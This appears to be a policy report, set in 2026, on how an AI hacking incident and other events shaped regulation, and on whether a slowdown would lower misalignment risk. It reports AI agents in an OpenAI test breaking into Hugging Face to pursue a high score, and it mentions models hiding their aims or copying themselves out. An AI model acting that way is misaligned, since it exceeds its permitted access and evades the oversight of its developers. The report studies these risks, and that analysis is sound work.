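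Nobody intended this harm, so it was an accident. It was also a mild case of misalignment, because the agents pursued a high score in ways OpenAI had not wanted. Responsibility was clear, since no criminal had ordered the attack and OpenAI admitted its role within a week of the first announcement. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, said the attack should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI. Kahn and Forlini asked whether it was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some security experts had thought necessary.

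The code theft had no victims the public could see. The Three Mile Island accident also had few or none, but unlike the theft, it drove people from their homes.

### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company had tightened security and added monitoring, which used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored.

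OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities had reached the level defined as critical in its safety policy. This may have been the first time a frontier developer agreed to slow work on one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the incident. OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's abilities in its announcement, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Astra had no part in the attack, so OpenAI might have delayed it even without the incident.

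Anthropic did not pause, and on 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic and Meta had both admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

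In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

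The legislators who sponsored the New York, Illinois and California safety laws called the incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They urged AI companies to agree at once on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify. They appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

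On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), whose title happens to use Kingdon's metaphor of a policy window. Its requests included independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment and tests that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). On the ladder these are reporting duties and limits on release. OpenAI also said it would support global standards that slowed advances in models' abilities, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

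Companies seldom ask for rules that they expect to hurt them more than their rivals. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had already accused the leading labs of wanting complicated rules that only they could follow. This may be partly true of OpenAI's list, but controls on CFCs worked even though DuPont also had a commercial reason to support them.

The incident also led to arguments for building more AI, although there was no enemy to defend against. From the response to 11 September, one would expect this only after a deliberate attack. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model, because the leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, of the University of Oxford, thought governments were more likely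 to restrict open models, but might then have to supply defensive AI themselves.

The incident helped people learn. METR and Redwood published a 91-page study on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's admission, a much shorter delay than for the Kemeny Commission's report on Three Mile Island. OpenAI had asked for the study and supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts, but it limited the investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could not investigate why staff had ignored the warnings in May and June.

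### Congress and the White House

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Under the bill, developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. "Throttling" here means slowing a system that is already running, so the bill would not cause a development slowdown in the strict sense.

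Rep. Ted Lieu's bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and could have to pay $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in such a test with the help of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

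Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objected that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and said lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The July incident gives his view some support, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but did not know for about a week that they had broken into Hugging Face.

Congress was mostly quiet in August. Attention rose again on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of putting competition ahead of safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and a Democratic senator demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get access to information about its models. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator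 had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). It was the only prominent federal proposal on the fifth rung of the ladder.

President Trump and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed any such limit. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that several bills were circulating but none had enough support to advance.

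Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a modest bill to require a kill switch that AI companies themselves would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections in November. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets a single senator stop a bill by objecting. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Few Senate bills have unanimous support, so his objection doesn't show how a normal vote would have gone.

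Two weeks later, Trump changed his tone. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditor's reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee the effort. He called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The same day, Trump said he would never stifle AI's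 growth.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing the next day, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to attend. Hobbhahn told the senators that the recent incidents "are our warning shots", and that they might not be so lucky next time. Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agreed that Congress should consider such liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, because criminal laws usually require proof of a person's intent.

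US senators disagreed about whether China would slow down if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted this and asked why a country that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let AI agents run wild.

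Gallego is probably right that China would restrict agents that cause trouble inside the country, since it already censors social media. But it could restrict the agents its citizens use and still train more capable models as fast as possible, so his argument is better evidence about limits on release than about limits on development. Peters and Ernst come from different parties, which suggests that the worry about China would persist after a change of majority.

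### States and other countries

American states were already legislating on AI safety before the incident. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York had also passed a law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report them. Illinois completed its law in July, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, counted all three states as having advanced such measures by 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the breach. The incident can't have inspired these laws, though it probably made them harder to weaken.

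California did more after the incident. On 8 September its governor signed two of four bills that OpenAI supported, which dealt with independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. Californian legislators introduce most bills early in the year, so the incident more likely helped these bills advance than prompted them. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and an advocacy group sued the company in California to stop its agents entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the lawsuit had no merit.

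The European Union, by contrast, had proposed relaxing parts of its AI law in November 2025. Stanciuc observes that OpenAI's requests resemble the kind of rules the EU had just agreed to cut back. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models and found them increasingly able to sustain long hacking operations. Such testing can warn a government, but it doesn't by itself prevent a model's release.

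During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and like that line it imposes no limits on either country. Trump soon played down further cooperation, saying that America was ahead and had no reason to want it.

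The table places the main responses on the ladder. "Before" and "after" refer to OpenAI's admission on 21 July.

| Response | Rung | Before or after |
|---|---|---|
| State safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | 3. Reporting duties, with audits in Illinois | Before, or under way |
| Executive order inviting companies to share models before release | 2. Voluntary fixes | Before |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | 4. Limits on release, for 19 days | Before |
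| OpenAI's training pause and delay of Astra | 2. Voluntary fixes, though they affected development | After |
| Subpoena, Senate investigation and hearing | 1. Inquiries | After |
| Channel between the United States and China | Closest to 3, but between governments | After |
| Accord between Trump and AI executives | 2. Voluntary fixes | After |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 3 and 4, if it passes | After |
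| Sanders's proposed pause | 5. Limits on development, if it passes | After |

### The midterms and the bills in December

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. If such losses continued, AI companies would look a little more like the American utilities of 1979, but one bad week is not enough to show that they will.

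No federal AI safety bill had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although its sponsor had been elected to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats and wanted a vote before the new Congress met. Its main competitor, the FRONTIER Act, would make large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It grew out of a draft that its sponsors had published seven weeks before OpenAI's admission and that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). On 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed to keep any state law that protects people better than the bill would. If Congress accepts her change, the bill will have become stricter since July, though perhaps more because of the election than the incident.

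Three House members from both parties were forming a group on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee of the House and Senate, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes, and before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light regulation. A veto threat usually pulls a bill towards what the president would accept, and Trump has so far accepted audits that companies arrange for themselves.

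### The school in Minab

The case with the most deaths was a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed about 120 children on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The American military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped it hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

AI's role in the deaths is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying a human makes the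 final decision in such strikes and that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

This counts as an unfinished inquiry on the ladder. There is also no public sign that the strike slowed the military use of AI. Five months later, Kahn and Forlini wrote that governments were giving AI agents increasing access to sensitive military and intelligence systems.

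A break-in that killed nobody led to far more activity on AI safety in Congress than a strike that killed about 120 children. Several differences could explain this. The children were foreigners who died in a war, and the strike could be blamed on old maps, careless officers, Palantir or Anthropic. The organisation that used the system was also the one investigating it. The contrast also fits the view of a commenter on lc's post, who thought that public outcry spares the part of a technology that governments want for themselves.

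The comparison suggests that who dies, and who was using the system, can affect the reaction more than how many die. If a commercial AI system killed 120 American children in an American school, the reaction would surely be much greater.

### What the public wanted

Most Americans say they want AI regulated. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. In that poll, 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. A poll by the Alliance for Secure AI found that 81 per cent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but the alliance campaigns for such policies, and few people would say they oppose safety.

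The word "guardrails" can refer to any measure from the weakest to the strictest, and a question about guardrails doesn't mention any drawback. Gallup included one in the spring of 2025 and found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

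These results don't show that the July incident changed many minds, since the pollsters asked different questions and large majorities already wanted rules in 2025. With support at 80 per cent, it had little room to grow. An incident could still make people care more about the issue, but the evidence on that is mixed. Sanders said AI was a major issue in the midterm campaign across the country, while Smith thinks it was rarely the main one. As Elmore suspected, people can want a slowdown and still vote on the cost of living.

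### Whether development slowed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence on the pace of development. METR used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

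Anthropic's progress was nearly the opposite of a slowdown, which shows that the incidents, the export controls and the accord together were too weak to cancel out its acceleration. But Anthropic was the company that had declined to pause, so its progress isn't direct evidence about OpenAI. It also doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have gone in an uneventful year.

OpenAI slowed down for a time, by its own account. On 28 September it halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The company's decision to put its largest planned training run on hold came closer to a real limit on development than anything else that followed the incident, but it was voluntary, applied only to OpenAI, and had no announced end date.

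The lasting delays look small. If a company's computing power triples every year and monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing that all its work requires, the company would fall about two months behind where it would have been without monitoring. OpenAI's delay from monitoring should be shorter, because the 20 per cent applies only to the work it monitors. The delay to Astra did not last long either, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest public models by early December.

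Companies also say they may hold more models back. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. In either case, outsiders would see fewer new models and could easily mistake a delay in release for a slowdown in development.

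### Two readings of the year

People who expect a disaster to curtail AI can find considerable support in these responses. A break-in that killed no one led to a bill in two days and a Senate hearing in ten weeks. It also helped persuade one of the leading companies to stop part of its training and then ask for binding rules. Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to signing a safety accord in about two weeks. If a theft of code and passwords can prompt this much action, an attack that emptied hospitals might prompt much more.

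Sceptics can point out that conditions for regulation were about as favourable as a harmless event could make them. The culprit confessed, politicians in both parties were worried, and the public already wanted rules, but Congress still passed nothing. The accord mostly repeated what companies were already doing, and the strictest federal measure of the year came before the incident and lasted 19 days. By contrast, Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September.

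The sceptics' reading fits the record better so far, but only four and a half months had passed by early December. Four and a half months after Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission had not yet reported, and the ban on funding gain-of-function research took more than five years. Interest in AI safety also lasted longer than the studies of mass shootings would predict for a single event. More alarming events followed, including the admissions by Anthropic and Meta, Coxon's resignation, and a series of failures in November that disrupted air travel, banking and email. Officials said those failures were not a cyberattack, but the disruption made people more afraid of one.

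The strongest reason to expect a tougher response after a real disaster is that the Trump administration has already acted quickly against what it saw as a threat to national security. In June it took two of the world's most capable models offline within days, without a new law and despite its dislike of regulation. It would probably do the same after an attack that killed thousands, and keep models offline for longer. But it did not try to stop Anthropic from training its next model, and Trump opposes limits on development because of the race with China. That reason would be just as strong after an attack, and stronger if China were behind it.

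## Whether a slowdown would lower the risk of misalignment

Even if a disaster led governments to slow AI development despite the race with China, a misalignment catastrophe might not become less likely, though people who hope for such a slowdown usually assume it would. The slowdown might end too soon, cover the wrong activities, or hold back the more careful of two rivals. A disaster that led to no slowdown might also leave the world in more danger than before.

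### The break-even point

A simple sum shows what someone has to believe to expect a benefit. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance of an early disaster | 30% |
| s | Chance that a disaster leads to a real slowdown in development | Varies |
| r0 | Later risk of a misalignment catastrophe if there is no disaster | 10% |
| rs | Later risk after a disaster and a slowdown | 6% |
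| rb | Later risk after a disaster without a slowdown | 12% |

Here rb is higher than r0 because a disaster could leave governments poorer, more suspicious of each other and keener on security-led AI development. The total later risk is:

*Total risk = (1 − d) × r0 + d × [s × rs + (1 − s) × rb]*

The possibility of a disaster makes no difference overall when this total equals r0. Subtracting (1 − d) × r0 from both sides and dividing by d leaves s × rs + (1 − s) × rb = r0, which gives:

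*Break-even value of s = (rb − r0) ÷ (rb − rs)*

With these numbers, the break-even value is 2 ÷ 6, or one third. If only 20 per cent of disasters led to a slowdown, the total risk would be 10.24 per cent, slightly higher than the 10 per cent without any disaster. If 60 per cent did, it would be 9.52 per cent. The break-even formula does not include the chance of a disaster, d, so d affects how much the total risk changes but not whether it rises or falls.

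In the example that opened this report, each of the claim's five links had a 70 per cent chance. Three of those links (people blame AI, somebody acts, and development slows) together make up s, which is about 34 per cent. That is barely above break-even, and the total risk falls only from 10 to 9.98 per cent. So someone could think every link fairly likely and still expect almost no reduction in risk.

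Even if every disaster led to a slowdown, the total risk would fall by only d × (r0 − rs), which is 1.2 percentage points here. That figure doesn't count the people the disaster itself kills. Governments would get the full four-point reduction, without anyone having to die first, if they adopted the same limits before a disaster.

The break-even value of s depends heavily on rs. If a slowdown reduced the risk only to 9 per cent, the break-even value would double to two thirds. If it left the risk above 10 per cent, no value of s would be high enough. Someone who thinks engineers would learn a lot from a disaster might set rb below r0, and then any chance of a slowdown would be a gain.

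### What a disaster reveals

A disaster can lower the risk of a later catastrophe and still be a good reason to raise estimates of that risk, because it is also evidence about how well people are governing AI.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be governing AI well or badly, and nobody knows which. If it is governing AI well, the chance of an early disaster is 10 per cent and the later risk is 4 per cent. If it is governing AI badly, the figures are 50 per cent and 16 per cent. Suppose also that any disaster makes governments more careful and cuts the later risk by a quarter.

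| What a forecaster knows | Estimate of the later risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9.0% |
| No disaster happened | 8.3% |
| A disaster happened, and governments became more careful | 10.5% |
| A disaster happened, but governments did not change (for comparison) | 14.0% |

After a disaster, the forecaster should think it 83 per cent likely that the world is governing AI badly. The forecaster's estimate of the risk of misalignment rises from 9 to 10.5 per cent, even though the disaster has made that risk 3.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

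Comparing 10.5 per cent with the 8.3 per cent for a world without a disaster would wrongly suggest that the disaster had done harm. The break-even formula can mislead in the same way if its three risks don't describe the same world with and without a disaster. Someone who uses their raised estimate as rb attributes to the disaster a risk that came from bad government already in place. The superforecasters' answers about a disaster are hard to interpret for the same reason.

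### Rules written against misuse

How far a slowdown lowers the risk of misalignment depends on what the new rules restrict. After a pandemic made with AI help, a government would probably tell companies to check their customers, make their models refuse questions about pathogens, and keep the most capable models closed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) separates misuse from loss of control. Safeguards determine whether a criminal can misuse a model, but whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

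Amodei proposes a law relevant to the second problem. It would require developers to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one in-house, then wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The table compares this law with a typical rule against misuse.

| Situation | Rule against misuse | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
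| A company starts training a more capable model. | No effect | The company must assess the risks first. |
| It uses the new model to design the next one. | No effect | It must wait. |
| The model hides its aims from its developers. | Little effect | Assessors have a chance to notice. |
| A criminal asks the model how to make a virus. | The model refuses, or the company spots the request. | Little direct effect |
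| A company wants to publish the weights of a very capable model. | The government forbids it. | Little direct effect |

A rule against misuse could be very strict and still not slow development, which would leave the world with rb and not rs. Such a rule would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover models that companies use internally.

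Some rules against misuse would also help against misalignment. Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model's weights also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. Limits on open-weight models would leave fewer capable systems in circulation if governments later wanted a pause.

Even rules aimed at the right activity may delay it very little. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects of several such rules in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about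 two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout.

Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, according to the medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The forecasts still suggest that a government could win great public approval by halting a famous training run after a disaster, yet delay dangerous abilities by less than a week.

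### What a pause could achieve

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models what longer pauses might do. It covers the period between AI that can do the engineering work of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Each month carries a risk from the AI systems already in use, and each advance adds a risk from training a stronger system. Safety research reduces both risks, and one year of it cuts the risk at every later stage by almost two thirds.

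Gan compares several policies in a model where one country leads and another starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race. | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months. | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months. | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months. | 7% |
| The leader alone slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. | 97% |
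| The leader alone must use older models for its research. | 87% |

The last two rules would make the leader safer if it had no rival, but with a rival they raise the total risk because they slow the leader late in the period, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and both countries have very dangerous models at once. The last rule closely resembles Amodei's waiting period. A rule can address the right problem and still make rs higher than r0 if only one country adopts it.

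These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the underlying level of risk from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumed that safety research makes steady progress, so the model can't be used to test whether it would. The table also assumes that the first country to reach the end of the period makes both countries safe, perhaps by defending the world against the other's AI. If the other country carries on instead, the figure for a joint 24-month pause is 79 per cent rather than 7.

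In the break-even formula, rs is an average over slowdowns as different as these. If half of them cut the risk to 4 per cent and the other half raised it to 14 per cent, the average would be 9 per cent. Two thirds of disasters would then have to produce a slowdown to break even.

### Displacement

If the United States restricted AI development after a disaster, the work might move abroad. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States leads China by about seven months. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

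A halted leader may have more time than its lead suggests. In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. If u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader halts, then, in the simplest version:

*Time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

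If the leader pauses and the follower does no copying, a six-month lead lasts six months. If the follower gets about four fifths of its progress from copying, the lead lasts twice as long, or 12 months. Protecting the leader's secrets well enough to halve the rate of copying would stretch the 12 months to 14.9, whereas slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would stretch it only to 13.5. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan inferred the four-fifths share from another group's guess about how long catching up would take.

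Twelve months may still be too short. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, so he expects China's cooperation to be necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This plan is more careful than an indefinite pause by one country, but China may not see the pause as a sign that the United States is serious. When American AI companies called for a slower pace in September, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

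Development could also continue in secret. Inspectors can find large data centres, but better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

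Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI that does research could speed up the improvement. On balance, he thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a catastrophic system. He doubts that they could stay confident for decades.

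*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check that countries have stopped banned research as well as banned training. Few people can currently advance frontier AI, and they need a lot of computing power to test ideas, so inspectors would have something to monitor. But checking what researchers think about is far more intrusive than counting chips. When Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, called for a halt to frontier training in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Carlsmith, who shares some of this worry, would find a system able to detect every secret project much more frightening than one that monitors data centres. That is a good reason to rely on monitoring chips and accept a shorter pause.

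One commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* thought that a disaster would help only if governments suppressed AI research internationally, at least as fiercely as they now oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. Carlsmith's argument suggests that this condition is too strict, because even a few years of imperfect limits could be worthwhile if researchers used the time well.

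### How long an agreement could last

If two countries paused together, each would worry that the other was cheating. Gan points out that cheating would become harder to prevent as the pause went on, even while both sides complied, because both would keep installing chips. In the model, a follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch the leader, but only 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The longer the pause had lasted, the less time the leader would have to notice and respond.

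Inspectors would have to look harder to make up for this, which costs money. In Gan's main example, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth once the follower needs less than about 6.9 months to catch up, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 32, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would keep it worthwhile until about month 25, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more to both.

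Gan chose the costs and benefits without evidence, so the dates mean little by themselves. The shrinking warning time is more believable, since it follows from the growing number of chips. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 11. A pause should therefore last longer if it limits the installation of new chips as well as the training of models.

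The need for monitoring also depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Gan assumes that each country would do best by secretly breaking the agreement while the other kept it. Carlsmith doubts this has to be true. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, but if nobody rushes, the chance is only 10 per cent. A government that believed those numbers might not want to cheat, as long as it trusted its rival to wait.

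Gan's numbers show how much beliefs about the danger matter. Gan values keeping the agreement at 2.5 for each country and undetected cheating at 3.2, assuming that a lone cheater runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 per cent and everything else stayed the same, cheating would be worth less than keeping the agreement. A disaster that convinced leaders in both countries of the danger could therefore make an agreement easier to keep as well as to reach.

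### Catch-up after a pause

The build-up of chips during a pause, usually called an "overhang", could cause trouble when the pause ends, even if everyone has obeyed the rules. If computing power doubles every six months, developers will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause as they had at the start. In Gan's model, that makes research four times as fast.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what would happen after a pause in AI development. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at their old speed from where they stopped, so the delay is permanent. The essay predicts an outcome somewhere between the two.

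Rapid catch-up after a slowdown might be worse than steady progress. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models, and the public would have less time to get used to them. But a company that paused alone would lose less if it could catch up rapidly afterwards.

Governments could limit the problem by lifting the cap in stages, as Finke proposes. If they doubled the permitted computing power every three months after a two-year pause, while the supply kept doubling every six months, developers would need another two years to use up the backlog. A gradual increase would not help if the pause ended because a country withdrew or a new government repealed the law, and a limit adopted in a panic might well end that way. Algorithms would also have improved in the meantime, since a cap on computing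 power doesn't stop people from developing better ones. Carlsmith suggests tightening the cap over time to allow for this.

### Whether safety research would be ready

A pause lowers the risk only if somebody makes progress on preventing misalignment during it. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of this research, because human researchers are few and slow. Some people who expect the research to be much harder would rather use the time to make humans more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks that would probably take more than a decade, which is longer than he expects a pause to last.

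A strict pause could also hold back the research it was meant to help. Researchers need capable models to study, and some methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful. Carlsmith would therefore let safety research continue and allow each further step in AI development once developers had shown it was safe. An American regulator could probably run such a system, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. An international system would be harder to run, because inspectors from rival countries would need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to judge whether its next model was safe.

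Finke looked at several treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies exactly when it has achieved its purpose and should end. A fixed end date would be simple, but developers could spend the last months preparing to expand. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to finish a frontier data centre. The organisation would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, which is the hardest question.

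A pause could also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would never lift it. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and protect people from other catastrophes, and a delay would postpone those benefits. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of misalignment by 0.1 percentage points, if only humanity's survival matters, or by 1 percentage point, if the aim is to save people who are alive now. By that standard, the four-point reduction in the opening example would justify a delay of between four and 40 years. He thinks the first few years would easily meet the standard, because researchers would solve the easier problems first.

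### Governments after the disaster

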